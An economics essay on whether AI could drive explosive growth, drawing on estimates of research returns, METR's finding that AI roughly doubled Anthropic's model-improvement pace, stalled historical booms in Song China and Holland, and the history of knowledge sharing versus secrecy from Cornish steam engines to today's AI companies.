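All four central estimates are above 1, several times the figure for the whole economy. But each combines a single measurement of progress with a broad initial assumption about r, and three of the ranges include values below 1. The count of authors also leaves out computing power. If researchers were running much larger experiments by the end of the period, research effort grew more than the number of authors, and the true r is lower than estimated.

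The chess program Stockfish offers better data. Volunteers have tested thousands of changes to it, and its developers have recorded both the tests and the resulting improvements since 2013. Testing grew by 23 per cent a year and efficiency by 55 per cent, so dividing the growth rates gives an r of 2.4. Fitting the full equation gives 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Division is accurate only if the growth rates have settled into a steady relationship, and here it overstated r almost threefold. The fitted r is below the threshold of 1, although the margin of error includes 1.

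Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, used a central value of 1.2 for r, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). This judgement draws on estimates like Epoch AI's, so it adds little independent evidence. On present data, r for AI software is somewhat more likely than not to be above 1, but a value well below 1 would not be very surprising.

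### What METR found at Anthropic

Direct evidence that AI is speeding up AI research became available in November 2026. Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

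The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

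Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that the public models alone could suggest one sudden jump and otherwise unchanged progress. Including unreleased internal models makes a sustained acceleration much more plausible.

METR attributes perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, though other causes were probably more important in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Such an improvement can speed up progress even if people invent it without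 AI's help.

Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR also found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

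A doubling in the pace of progress requires far more than a doubling of research labour, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The calculation goes roughly as follows:

1. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better software. If each supplied half of the earlier progress and training runs grow no faster than before, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
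2. Better software comes from research labour and from computing power for experiments. If both matter equally and only labour increases, the increase in labour has to be the square of the increase in progress, or four to nine times.
3. Ideas get harder to find after months of faster progress, so the figure today might be about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times, which is close, but people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them. In July, Thomas Kwa argued in METR's *Notes* that coding agents alone gave a speed-up of more than two times, based on an eightfold increase in the code that Anthropic's contributors merged each day. His figure is a lower limit, so it does not conflict with the staff's estimate.

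Cotra's second step may understate the labour required. *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023) found that research equipment and research labour are harder to substitute for each other than the squaring rule assumes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 to 0.8 rather than 1. At 0.75, tripling progress with the same equipment would take about 17 times as much labour instead of nine times, and even unlimited labour could raise progress at most eightfold. The elasticity estimates come from American patents between 1968 and 2019 and may not apply to AI laboratories, but they suggest that a shortage of computing power for experiments could seriously limit progress.

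We can't infer r from METR's result, because progress could speed up whether r is above or below 1. If AI had given Anthropic's researchers a single large boost and r were below 1, progress would be fast at first and then slow down, as in the example of research effort rising tenfold overnight. If r is above 1 and AI does nearly all of the research, the pace should keep rising even if the supply of chips stays constant. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Another year or two of data would be more informative about r than the doubling is.

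The assessment also concerns the benchmark scores of one company's models. METR is uncertain how these scores relate to wider real-world ability, and if they grew twice as fast, the effect on what customers can do could be small or large. Anthropic's software could improve very quickly while TFP in farming or construction hardly changed.

Rapid progress in AI software would affect the rest of the economy mainly by increasing the supply of research effort. The gain from that effort would still depend on the returns to research for TFP, which are much lower than those for software. With research effort growing by about 5 per cent a year, all past research amounts to roughly 20 years of work at today's level. Making that total ten times as large within a decade would take another 180 years' worth of current research, or an average of 18 times today's effort. At an r of 0.25 to 0.32, technology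 would then be 1.8 to 2.1 times its starting level, which is growth of 6 to 8 per cent a year. This assumes that the extra effort includes laboratories, prototypes and trials as well as thinking. If AI supplied only the thinking, the gain would be smaller.

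## Checking whether growth could stall, as earlier bursts of invention did

Steady growth requires research effort to keep expanding, but several societies before the Industrial Revolution became more inventive and prosperous for a time and then stopped. In *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history* (2002), the sociologist Jack Goldstone calls these episodes *efflorescences*, sustained periods in which population, living standards, cities and technology all advance together. He gives medieval Europe, Golden Age Holland and Qing China as examples.

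If Goldstone is right, rapid growth had started many times before Britain industrialized, and Britain was unusual mainly because its growth continued. *Dating the Great Divergence* (Goldstone, 2021) argues that even Britain and Holland had no sustained strong growth in income per person before 1750, and perhaps none before 1800. AI could likewise cause a real boom that ends after a few decades.

### Song China, Holland and Qing China

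Growth accounts now exist for several of these episodes. The figures below, in per cent a year, come from Broadberry and Zhai (2025), in *Innovation and the Great Divergence*:

| Place and period | Output | Population | Output per person | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song China, 980s–1120s | 0.78 | 0.87 | −0.09 | 0.13 |
| China, 1120s–1400s | −0.18 | −0.20 | 0.02 | −0.03 |
| Ming China, 1400s–1620s | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.03 | −0.18 |
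| Qing China, 1690s–1840s | 0.40 | 0.70 | −0.30 | −0.10 |
| Holland, 1540s–1620s | 1.92 | 1.05 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Holland, 1620s–1660s | −0.18 | 0.68 | −0.86 | −0.95 |
| Holland, 1660s–1720s | 0.08 | −0.04 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

Under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127), Chinese ironmasters smelted iron with coke, more than six centuries before British ones did. Potters exported porcelain in large quantities, and farmers adopted seed drills and a quick-ripening rice from Champa, in what is now Vietnam. *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence* (Broadberry, Guan and Li, 2021) estimates that total output nearly tripled between 980 and 1120, while population grew 3.4-fold. Income per person rose by 23 per cent by 1020, then fell by 28 per cent by 1120. Jurchen invaders captured the capital, Kaifeng, in 1127, and the Mongols completed their conquest of the rest of China in 1279. By 1400 total output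 was 40 per cent below its 1120 level.

These estimates probably miss much of what was new. In an earlier version of the Chinese series, grain harvests determined about three-quarters of base-year output, iron had a weight of half a per cent, and silk, tea, printing and shipping had no series of their own (Van Zanden and Bolt 2021, *Two concerns about the interpretation of the estimates of historical national accounts*).

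The Song productivity gain also depends on Broadberry and Zhai's assumption that human capital did not grow during the period. They measure human capital by the number of book titles, but their data on titles begin only in 1131. If human capital had grown as fast as the population, TFP would have fallen by 0.04 per cent a year instead of rising by 0.13. The inventions themselves are better evidence of a burst than the growth accounts are.

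The Dutch figures are much firmer. Income per person in Holland, the richest Dutch province, roughly doubled between the 1540s and the 1620s. Dutch shipbuilders developed the fluyt, a ship with a tube-like hull designed to hold as much cargo as possible. Fishermen gutted, salted and barrelled herring at sea, and windmills pumped water off farmland. Income and total factor productivity then both fell by about 30 per cent by the 1660s. The Dutch still knew how to build ships, but productivity also falls when merchants have less work for their ships.

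Van Zanden and van Leeuwen (2011) conclude in *The character of growth before ‘modern economic growth’* that a surge of technological change between 1540 and 1620 was followed by much slower progress. Dutch patents peaked in the 1620s and 1630s, then slowly declined.

Qing China grew after 1690 mainly by adding people. On Broadberry, Guan and Li's figures, output rose by 82 per cent by 1840 while population nearly tripled, so income per person fell by 36 per cent. An efflorescence is supposed to raise living standards, so this fall would disqualify Qing China. But the series depends on grain, as before, so Goldstone's classification could still hold if trade and crafts grew much faster than harvests.

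### Whether Holland really stalled

Goldstone calls Holland a classic efflorescence because its income per person in 1800–07 was only 4.4 per cent higher than in the 1590s. Van Zanden and Bolt object that he compares peaks with troughs. They fit a trend to every year from 1348 to 1807 and find steady growth of 0.2 per cent a year, with no statistically significant break.

That trend is so slow that income takes about 350 years to double. A break would also be hard to detect with these tests because the data are so erratic. Income per person supposedly rose by 24 per cent in 1547 alone. Van Zanden and van Leeuwen's own growth accounts show productivity growth falling from about 0.7 per cent a year before 1620 to little more than 0.1 per cent after 1665, which is a stall by any standard relevant to AI.

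A more useful objection, from Broadberry's *Historical national accounting and dating the Great Divergence*, is that Goldstone's term covers two different patterns. After growing, an economy can either shrink back to where it started or stay on a plateau. Suppose two economies both grow by 1 per cent a year for 20 years. Over the next 20 years, the first loses the whole gain while the second stays at its new level. After five such cycles, or 200 years, the first is no richer than before and the second is 2.7 times as rich.

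According to Broadberry, growth in China was followed by reversals, while growth in Britain and Holland was followed by plateaus. A plateau seems the more likely danger for AI, because firms would presumably keep using the systems they already had. Output would then stay at its higher level, but growth would return to roughly its old rate.

### Why the bursts ended

Invasion may explain why the Song boom ended, but not why total factor productivity (TFP) failed to recover during two centuries of relative peace under the Ming. The measured decline of 0.18 per cent a year may be an artefact, because it reflects a rapid rise in the number of book titles, which are used to measure human capital. If human capital had only kept pace with population, TFP would have been almost flat, but there would still have been no second burst.

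War is an even weaker explanation in the Dutch case. Holland grew rapidly from the mid-1570s while it was fighting Spain. English and French trade barriers seriously damaged its shipping, but they began in the 1650s, after productivity had peaked.

Population growth explains much of the fall in Chinese incomes. Under the Qing, population grew by 0.70 per cent a year and farmland by only 0.27 per cent. Population growth explains much less of the slow productivity growth, because growth accounts measure the loss of land per person separately. Holland's population stopped growing after the 1660s, yet its productivity never again grew as it had before 1620.

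Limits on energy could also have capped incomes. Broadberry, Guan and Li put the ceiling at $1,500 to $2,000 per person in 1990 prices for a small pre-industrial state, and at not much more than $1,000 for a country as large as China. Their estimate for China reaches about $1,000 in 1020. However, Song ironmasters already had coke and the Dutch had peat. Neither had an engine that could turn heat into motion, so the energy limit was partly due to a lack of knowledge.

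Mokyr argues that earlier bursts of invention stalled because people had techniques without understanding why they worked. Broadberry and Zhai cite a similar argument by the economist Justin Yifu Lin, who says Chinese inventors learned from experience and did not move on to systematic experiment and science. They support it by showing that the number of famous scientists grew faster in Britain than in China from the seventeenth century. Holland is harder to explain this way, because it had high literacy and scientists as good as Christiaan Huygens. Mokyr could reply that Huygens's physics was of little use to a shipbuilder in 1660. That is plausible, but anything else that first appeared in the eighteenth century would fit the timing equally well.

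### Cardwell's law and Frey's account

The British historian Donald Cardwell observed that "no nation has been very creative for more than an historically short period" (quoted in Econlib's *Cardwell’s Cage and How to Break Free*). Mokyr named this pattern Cardwell's law. He argues in *Cardwell's Law and the Political Economy of Technological Progress* (1994) that it occurs because groups who expect to lose from an innovation try to use politics to suppress it.

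Mokyr thinks Europe escaped such a stall because it was politically divided. He writes, in a passage in SKMurphy's *Joel Mokyr on Creative Forces and Cardwell’s Law* (2012), that rulers had to tolerate new ideas because a rival state might adopt them or the inventors might leave. China, Russia and the Ottoman Empire lacked this pressure. Lin also blames China's bureaucracy and its political and ideological unity.

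In 1670 the Dutch merchant fleet could carry more than twice as much as the British one, and by 1780 the reverse was true. The Dutch lost their lead, but European technology kept advancing. Cardwell's law is therefore a better guide to whether the United States will stay ahead in AI than to whether AI will keep improving somewhere.

The law is also hard to refute, because "historically short" could mean 50 years or 300. It needs evidence that particular groups blocked particular inventions, which the growth accounts don't contain.

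In *How Progress Ends* (2025), the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey applies the history of stalled growth to AI. He examines Song China, the Dutch Republic, Victorian Britain, Japan and the Soviet Union, and concludes that nobody can count on AI to produce a major advance. He argues that decentralised societies are good at exploring new technologies, while bureaucracies are good at expanding the use of those that work. Growth stagnates when institutions suited to one task fail to adapt to the other.

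AI development could have this problem. Training the largest models is very expensive, which favours a few companies that pursue similar methods. If those methods reached a limit, fewer people might be working on alternatives. Researchers could check for this by tracking how many independent developers are near the frontier and how often a newcomer introduces an important method. A decline in these measures would support Frey's argument. But AI could also make exploration cheaper by letting a small team try thousands of ideas.

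Frey's explanation has the same weakness as Cardwell's law. Once growth has stopped, anyone can say that institutions failed to adapt, so analysts have to choose the signs of that failure beforehand.

### Four ways AI could stall, and how to tell

*Easy discoveries could run out.* OpenAI's model obtained results on about 9 per cent of the problems on the company's list of open problems, and a new model with the same budget could be tested on the rest. If it also obtained results on 9 per cent, improvements in AI would be offsetting the greater difficulty of the remaining problems. If it managed only 1 per cent, that would suggest the first model had succeeded mainly on easy problems. Outside mathematics, a steady rise in the research cost of each useful drug or material would be a sign that easy discoveries were running out.

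The best reply is that AI research effort need not depend on population. Song China needed more people to get more inventors, and modern countries can't keep raising the share of their workers who do research forever. If research productivity keeps falling at the rate it has in America, research effort has to grow by about 5.5 per cent a year to keep progress steady. AI research effort could easily grow faster than that while the supply of computing power is growing by tens of per cent a year. But if that supply eventually grew by only 3 per cent a year and software stopped improving, research effort would again grow too slowly to keep progress steady.

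*AI could produce results that nobody can build on.* This would resemble Jenner's vaccine, which worked but led to no others for decades. It would be a warning sign if AI discoveries led to further discoveries less often than human ones of the same age, or if techniques found by AI stopped improving after the first version. A long list of proofs, materials or protein designs that led to little further work would be worrying even if every item was correct.

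However, AI systems could use results that no person understands, and could explain some of them to people, as one system did for Dana Moshkovitz. The danger seems greater when a design passes its tests but neither people nor AI can explain why. Even then, trial and error can achieve a lot, as Hargreaves showed with the spinning jenny.

*Political resistance could stop people using AI.* One sign of Cardwell's law would be governments or professional bodies keeping AI out of work where it had already proved cheaper and at least as safe. That would be better evidence than the number of restrictions, since many are ordinary safety rules. Howitt expects this kind of resistance, and Mokyr fears that institutions will adapt too slowly.

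International rivalry is the main reason to expect such resistance to fail. A country that banned AI from designing cars would lose sales to one that allowed it. But local hospitals, schools and courts have few foreign competitors, so resistance could last much longer there. Rivalry might also protect AI developers less than it protected European inventors. A persecuted craftsman could take his skills across a border, but an AI developer also needs advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. The governments that control the supply of those chips could together slow AI development almost everywhere.

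*Investment could fall sharply.* Spending on chips and data centres would drop, and developers would cancel large training runs. A shortage of capital did not cause the Dutch stall. Interest rates in the eighteenth-century Netherlands were very low, and savers had so much money that they lent large sums abroad. *The Anatomy of Start-Stop Growth* finds that changes in the accumulation of capital and other inputs also explain relatively little of modern growth reversals.

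AI may be more vulnerable because investment buys much of the research effort. If a stock of AI chips grows by 50 per cent a year while 20 per cent of the old chips go out of service, annual purchases equal 70 per cent of the existing stock. If investors then cut purchases by half, the stock would still grow by 15 per cent in the next year. If purchases stayed at that level, growth would fade and the stock would level off at 1.75 times its initial size. The stock would shrink immediately only if purchases fell by more than 71 per cent.

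A financial crash would therefore not stop AI research immediately, and the equipment would remain useful. British railway investment slumped after the mania of the 1840s, but railways made their largest contribution to growth between 1850 and 1870. A war that destroyed or cut off the leading chip factories in Taiwan could be worse, because money alone could not quickly replace them. Even then, trained models and research results, unlike a craftsman's skill, would survive as copies in many places.

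### A stall in AI and a stall in the economy

AI could keep improving while its effect on the economy stalled. Something similar may have happened in Ming China. The number of book titles grew by 1.33 per cent a year between the 1400s and the 1620s, or about eighteenfold, while income per person rose by only about 7 per cent. Many of the new books were novels and guides to the civil service examinations, so the number of titles was a poor measure of useful knowledge. Benchmark scores could be a poor measure too, if they rose mainly on tasks that few customers needed. In this kind of stall, models would improve while productivity stayed flat in the firms that used them most. Flat productivity across the economy would be weaker evidence, since most firms still use AI lightly.

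Conversely, productivity could keep growing for years after AI stopped improving, because firms would still be adopting it. Suppose that existing systems could eventually raise output by 12 per cent and that firms had so far achieved a quarter of this. Spreading the other 9 points over 15 years would add about 0.6 percentage points a year to growth. Someone looking only at productivity figures might not notice the stall for a decade, because growth would slow only once most firms had caught up.

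## Checking whether new knowledge will spread: open sharing and secrecy

Easy access to knowledge is central to Mokyr's explanation of industrialization, but access depends partly on whether people are willing to share what they know. During the Industrial Revolution, some inventors published their results every month, while others kept trade secrets or took competitors to court. AI companies now publish many of their systems' discoveries but withhold much of what they know about building those systems.

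Mokyr notes that the French *Encyclopédie* described craft skills that artisans had kept secret from outsiders, and he cites research linking access to it with technological progress. The link doesn't prove that the books caused the progress, since prosperous and inventive towns may have bought more copies. Cleveland ironmasters and Cornish mining engineers provide more direct evidence of what sharing could achieve.

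### Ironmasters and mine managers

In the Cleveland iron district of north-east England, competing firms told each other how well their new blast furnaces worked. *Collective invention* (Allen, 1983) gave this kind of sharing its name, and Nuvolari's *Open source software development* describes how it worked between 1850 and 1875. A firm would build a slightly taller furnace or use a hotter air blast, then report the results at engineering meetings or in journals. If the change had cut costs, the next firm took it a little further. Furnaces grew from about 50 feet to 80 feet or more, and the temperature of the air blast rose from about 600 to 1,400 degrees Fahrenheit, both of which saved fuel.

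Nobody could predict from theory how a new furnace would perform, so each firm learned a lot from the others' experiments. The engineers who designed the furnaces worked for many firms, and published results advertised their skill. Most ironmasters also owned local ore mines or had rights to them, and better furnaces anywhere in the district made that ore more valuable.

Cornish mine owners had similar reasons to share. Their copper and tin mines flooded, and coal for the pumping engines came by sea from Wales, so fuel was expensive. Investors often held shares in several mines, so they cared how well engines performed on average, as well as at any one mine. In 1811 a group of mine managers started a monthly publication, *Lean's Engine Reporter*, which gave the design, operating methods and fuel efficiency of pumping engines across the county. Donald Cardwell contrasted it with the "furtive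 secrecy" that had surrounded many earlier improvements to the steam engine.

The *Reporter* measured efficiency by an engine's *duty*, the number of pounds of water it could raise by one foot with a bushel (84 pounds) of coal. Nuvolari (2001), in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*, quotes the engineer William Pole, who wrote in 1844 that average duty had risen from 28 million to more than 50 million since 1821. The duty of the best engines had risen from 47 million to more than 100 million. The average engine therefore needed at least 44 per cent less coal for the same work, and average duty had risen by about 2.5 per cent a year. A bushel of good coal releases roughly 900 million foot-pounds of heat, so even the best engines turned only about 11 per cent of it into useful work.

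The *Reporter* can't explain all of this improvement. In 1812 Richard Trevithick built the high-pressure engine that became the standard Cornish design, and he let anyone copy it. Mining was also expanding, which gave engineers many new engines to try ideas on. When the mines declined after the 1850s, average duty slowly fell, although the *Reporter* continued until 1904.

Publishing the Cornish results did not convince everyone. Nuvolari reports in *Data for engineering design* that engineers elsewhere in Britain mostly preferred Watt's low-pressure engine until at least the late 1840s. In 1838 one engineer argued that the Cornish figures were physically impossible, and a year later a defender of Lancashire practice called them "gross exaggerations". The theory of heat at the time could not explain why high-pressure steam saved so much fuel. But Lancashire also had cheap coal and, before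 the 1840s, no economical high-pressure boiler for its mills, so cost may have delayed adoption more than doubt did.

### Watt's patent and Britain's export bans

Cornish engineers shared their designs partly because they had disliked Watt's patent on the separate condenser. Parliament extended the 1769 patent to 1800, and Watt and his partner, Matthew Boulton, charged each mine a third of what their engine saved in coal compared with a Newcomen engine. The best Newcomen engines had a duty of 7 to 10 million, and Watt's eventually reached 26 million. A mine that spent £1,000 a year on coal with a Newcomen engine of duty 9 million would spend about £346 with a Watt engine of duty 26 million. It would owe Boulton and Watt £218, a third of the £654 saving, and keep the other £436.

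The royalty therefore left most adopters better off, and Boulton and Watt put up 49 pumping engines in Cornwall between 1777 and 1801. They did more harm by stopping others from improving the engine. Their patent was broad enough to cover any engine with a separate condenser, and they refused to license it to other engineers. Jonathan Hornblower built a two-cylinder engine in 1781, but Boulton and Watt obstructed his attempts to develop it. Nuvolari concludes that the patent seriously slowed innovation in steam, and Bessen and Nuvolari, in *Diffusing new technology without dissipating rents*, describe a period when fuel efficiency stagnated.

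In 2011, the economists George Selgin and John Turner argued that Watt's patent did not hold back high-pressure engines, which could work without a condenser, and may even have encouraged inventors to develop them to avoid infringing it. The patent also gave Boulton a reason to invest in Watt's engine, which took seven years to reach commercial use after it was patented.

Events after 1800 give some support to both sides. Once the royalties ended, mine owners neglected their engines, and efficiency did not begin to rise steadily until after 1811, so the patent can't have been the only obstacle. But the later gains came from small improvements by many engineers, which Boulton and Watt had tried to prevent. The patent probably delayed better pumping engines by some years. It is much harder to argue that the patent delayed economic growth as a whole, because steam contributed little to growth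 before 1830.

Cornish steam engineers largely stopped taking out patents after 1812. Cornwall accounted for 9.4 per cent of British steam patents up to that year and 0.9 per cent over the next 40 years, while its engines became the most efficient in the country. When Arthur Woolf tried to charge royalties on a patented engine, most mine owners waited for the patent to expire in 1818.

Patents can also spread knowledge, because inventors have to describe their inventions to get a patent. Mokyr reports that cheap magazines published many of these descriptions from the 1820s, but that inventors patented only about one in six important inventions.

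Britain tried to keep its techniques at home by banning skilled artisans from emigrating and by restricting machinery exports until 1843. These measures did not work well. William Gilmour, a mechanic who had worked with textile machinery in Scotland, reached New England in 1815 and built a power loom for a local cotton company. According to Bessen and Nuvolari, he could not make it work until a weaver with experience of English looms showed him how. The Americans therefore needed the skills of at least two migrants as well as a design.

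### When inventors share

Gilmour did not patent this loom. He gave the drawings to a leading Rhode Island mechanic for $10, and the owner who had commissioned it encouraged other manufacturers to use it. Bessen and Nuvolari use a simple model to explain why such sharing could make business sense.

Suppose that hand looms produce a length of cloth for $10 and power looms produce it for $6, including the cost of capital. Few people know how to build and run power looms, so most cloth still comes from hand looms and the price stays near $10. A power-loom firm earns about $4 on each length. If it cuts its cost to $5, it earns about $5 whether or not it shares the method with other power-loom firms, because they can't expand fast enough to push the price down. If it does share, they may share their own improvements in return.

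This changes once power looms have replaced hand looms and any firm can build more of them. Competition pushes the price down to $6. A firm that keeps its $5 method to itself now earns $1 on each length. If it shares the method, the price falls to $5 and it earns nothing. In the full model, a patent on the same improvement is now worth more than four times as much as before.

Bessen and Nuvolari compare the model with three historical cases:

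| | American power looms | American Bessemer steel | Cornish pumping engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main period of sharing | 1817–1833 | 1867–1877 | 1811–1870 |
| What limited expansion | Skilled mechanics and managers | Engineers who knew the process | Suitable mines and skilled engineers |
| Improvement | 79% less labour per yard than hand looms by 1835 | 78% fall in the price of steel rails, after subtracting the cost of pig iron | Average duty up from 28 million to over 50 million, 1821–1844 |

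Part of the gain in weaving came from the original English power loom. Between 1819 and 1835, when American mills already had power looms, labour per yard fell by 48 per cent.

Patents earned little while the old methods survived. The Boston Manufacturing Company could charge a one-time fee of $15 per loom for a patent licence, but a loom in its own mill earned more than $200 a year. Power looms had completely replaced hand looms for coarse cloth by 1833, and the number of loom patents then rose sharply. The steelmakers shared their knowledge inside a patent pool, whose members had to open their plants to each other. They closed the pool to new members in 1877, the first year American Bessemer steel made up more than half of all rails. Bessen and Nuvolari (2016), in *Knowledge Sharing Among Inventors*, also found that sharing sometimes coexisted with patents. But inventors shared in all three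 cases, so the cases can't show how often inventors keep their knowledge secret under the same conditions.

AI companies have a strong reason to keep their best methods secret long before AI has replaced people, because they compete with each other as well as with human workers. If a person charges $100 for a task and two AI companies can each do it for $1, the price will stay near $100 only if both are short of chips. Customers can also switch between AI systems much more easily than a mine could replace its engine. The model would predict sharing if the companies competed only with human workers, because people still do most of the work that AI might eventually do, and shortages of chips and expert staff limit how fast the companies can expand.

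### What AI companies publish and withhold

AI research used to be more open. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it left the model's size, training data and training methods out of its technical report, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun to delay strategically important papers on generative AI by six months.

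The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics at Stanford and other universities compile, scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their data, computing, models and the models' effects. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 41 in December 2025. The academics changed the criteria for the December 2025 round, so the 17-point fall does not measure the loss of openness exactly. In that round, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

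Companies also withhold evidence about how fast they are progressing. Anthropic justified its redactions from METR's assessment by saying that publishing the evidence could speed up other developers. This is plausible, because competitors would learn where to use AI from data on how much it helps with each kind of research.

Secrecy about methods has sometimes been short-lived. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a reasoning model, without explaining in detail how it had trained the model. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as o1 on a mathematics competition test. DeepSeek published its training method and the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so others could run and modify it. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that such open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average.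 The estimate covers only released models, so companies with better unreleased models had a longer lead.

Developers can also get round secrecy by *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek used R1 to prepare about 800,000 examples and trained smaller models on them. One of these scored 72.6 per cent on the mathematics test, compared with 47 per cent when DeepSeek trained the same base model by trial and error instead. A developer can therefore copy many of a model's abilities without knowing how it was trained. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to build competing models this way, and OpenAI made o1 harder to copy by hiding its full reasoning from users.

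Employees take knowledge with them when they move, as Gilmour did. In 2025 Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for a new AI laboratory and made Shengjia Zhao, one of ChatGPT's creators, its chief scientist. California, where many AI companies are based, does not enforce most contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law still applies, but it can't easily stop researchers from using their experience of which approaches tend to fail.

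### Building AI, using AI and sharing its discoveries

The ability to use AI can spread widely even if few people know how to build it. Cornish mines could install Watt engines while Boulton and Watt prevented anyone else from developing them, and a firm today can use AI to write software without knowing how its developer trained it. cpwalker's *A Second Industrial Enlightenment* cites a January 2026 report that professional mathematicians were stunned by the progress amateurs had made using AI tools on long-standing problems. Access to AI would shrink if companies kept their strongest models for themselves.

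An AI's discoveries can spread even if the company keeps the model private. When OpenAI published its 372 mathematical results, anyone could build on the proofs, but only OpenAI could give the unreleased model new problems. Mathematical results bring prestige and mostly have little commercial value, so companies lose little by publishing them.

Commercially valuable discoveries may spread less. A drug company has to disclose a molecule to patent it, but a manufacturer can use a better process for years without telling anyone. A US appeals court ruled in 2022 that only a human can be an inventor under patent law. If an AI system made an invention with no significant human contribution, its owner might have to rely on secrecy, and the public would not get the description that a patent requires.

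Records of failure are useful too. The *Engine Reporter* let engineers compare poor engines with good ones, and cpwalker argues that AI-driven science needs similar incentives to share failures and surprises. Google DeepMind, for example, reported that 68.5 per cent of 200 candidate solutions from its mathematics agent Aletheia were fundamentally flawed. Other researchers can use such results to judge how much checking they need to do.

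The number of papers published is a poor measure of how well knowledge circulates, because publishing more does not guarantee that people will use each other's work. cpwalker cites a study in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while follow-on engagement between scientists fell by 22 per cent. The scientists who chose to use AI may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

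### Duplicated work and internal sharing

Secrecy makes companies repeat each other's work. Suppose five companies do equal amounts of research, and the speed of progress rises with the square root of research effort (λ = 0.5 in the idea production function). If they pool their results and divide up the work, they advance √5, or about 2.2, times as fast as each would if they all kept their results secret.

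A company with enough AI researchers could make up for this by itself. If AI raised one company's research effort fivefold, that company would advance as fast as all five did when they shared. The other four, still working alone, would advance at 45 per cent of its speed. A company running thousands of AI researchers can give them all each new result immediately, whereas Cornish engineers had to wait for the next monthly report. It also doesn't have to worry that one will withhold a result to protect a patent or a reputation.

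Many copies of one model may keep trying the same ideas. cpwalker quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who observed in 2025 that a language model asked ten times to reflect on a book chapter would give much the same answer each time. Nuvolari thinks that Cornish engineers' continued experiments with alternatives to the standard engine helped them avoid settling on an inferior design. A company could give its copies different instructions or use several models, but rival companies with different methods might still try a wider range of ideas.

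The effect of secrecy on outsiders depends on whether the gap between them and the leader grows. If they stay three months behind, they improve as fast as the leader, only later, and secrecy does the economy little harm. But if the leader doubles its pace while outsiders continue at the old one, a gap of three months' progress at the old pace would grow to 15 months' progress after a year.

Evaluators with access to unreleased models could measure this gap every few months without revealing how the models work. A growing gap would suggest that internal sharing was helping the leader more than leaks, distillation and staff movement were helping everyone else. It would not show how much work the companies were duplicating. To find that out, researchers could wait until one company published a new method and ask the others whether they already had it. If most did, secrecy had mainly wasted effort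 on duplicate work, but if most did not and their models improved quickly once they adopted the method, secrecy had been slowing their progress.

Growth in the rest of the economy depends more on how quickly other firms can use AI's discoveries than on the gap between AI companies. Researchers could track how many AI-designed drugs, materials and industrial processes competitors can license, copy or read about within, say, five years. Growth could still be rapid if that number were low, because an AI company could use its discoveries itself or sell the resulting products. But the gains would then depend on how fast that company could expand, and it might use its profits to keep competitors out, as Aghion warns.

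## Judging how forecasters have used the analogy

In the 1990s, long before any AI system could do research, forecasters were already using the Industrial Revolution as a precedent for explosive growth. Some forecasters extrapolate past growth rates without explaining what caused them, while others look for a mechanism that AI might restart. Those who expect slow growth mostly cite the delays before steam and electricity raised productivity.

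### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson treated world output over two million years as a series of periods, or modes, each with its own steady growth rate. The figures below are from a May 2000 revision of Hanson (1998), *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*:

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed compared with the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – |
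| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 144 times |

Hanson then assumed that the next mode would outpace industry by a similar ratio. With a ratio of 144, the world economy's doubling time would fall from industry's 6.3 years (about 329 weeks) to about 2.3 weeks. The other two ratios give 2.1 and 1.3 weeks.

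Hanson generalizes from a few unique events. History contains one change from hunting to farming and one from farming to industry, and he gets a third ratio only by counting the evolution of brains, which is not economic growth. Nobody can tell from so few cases how large jumps in the growth rate usually are, or whether there will be another.

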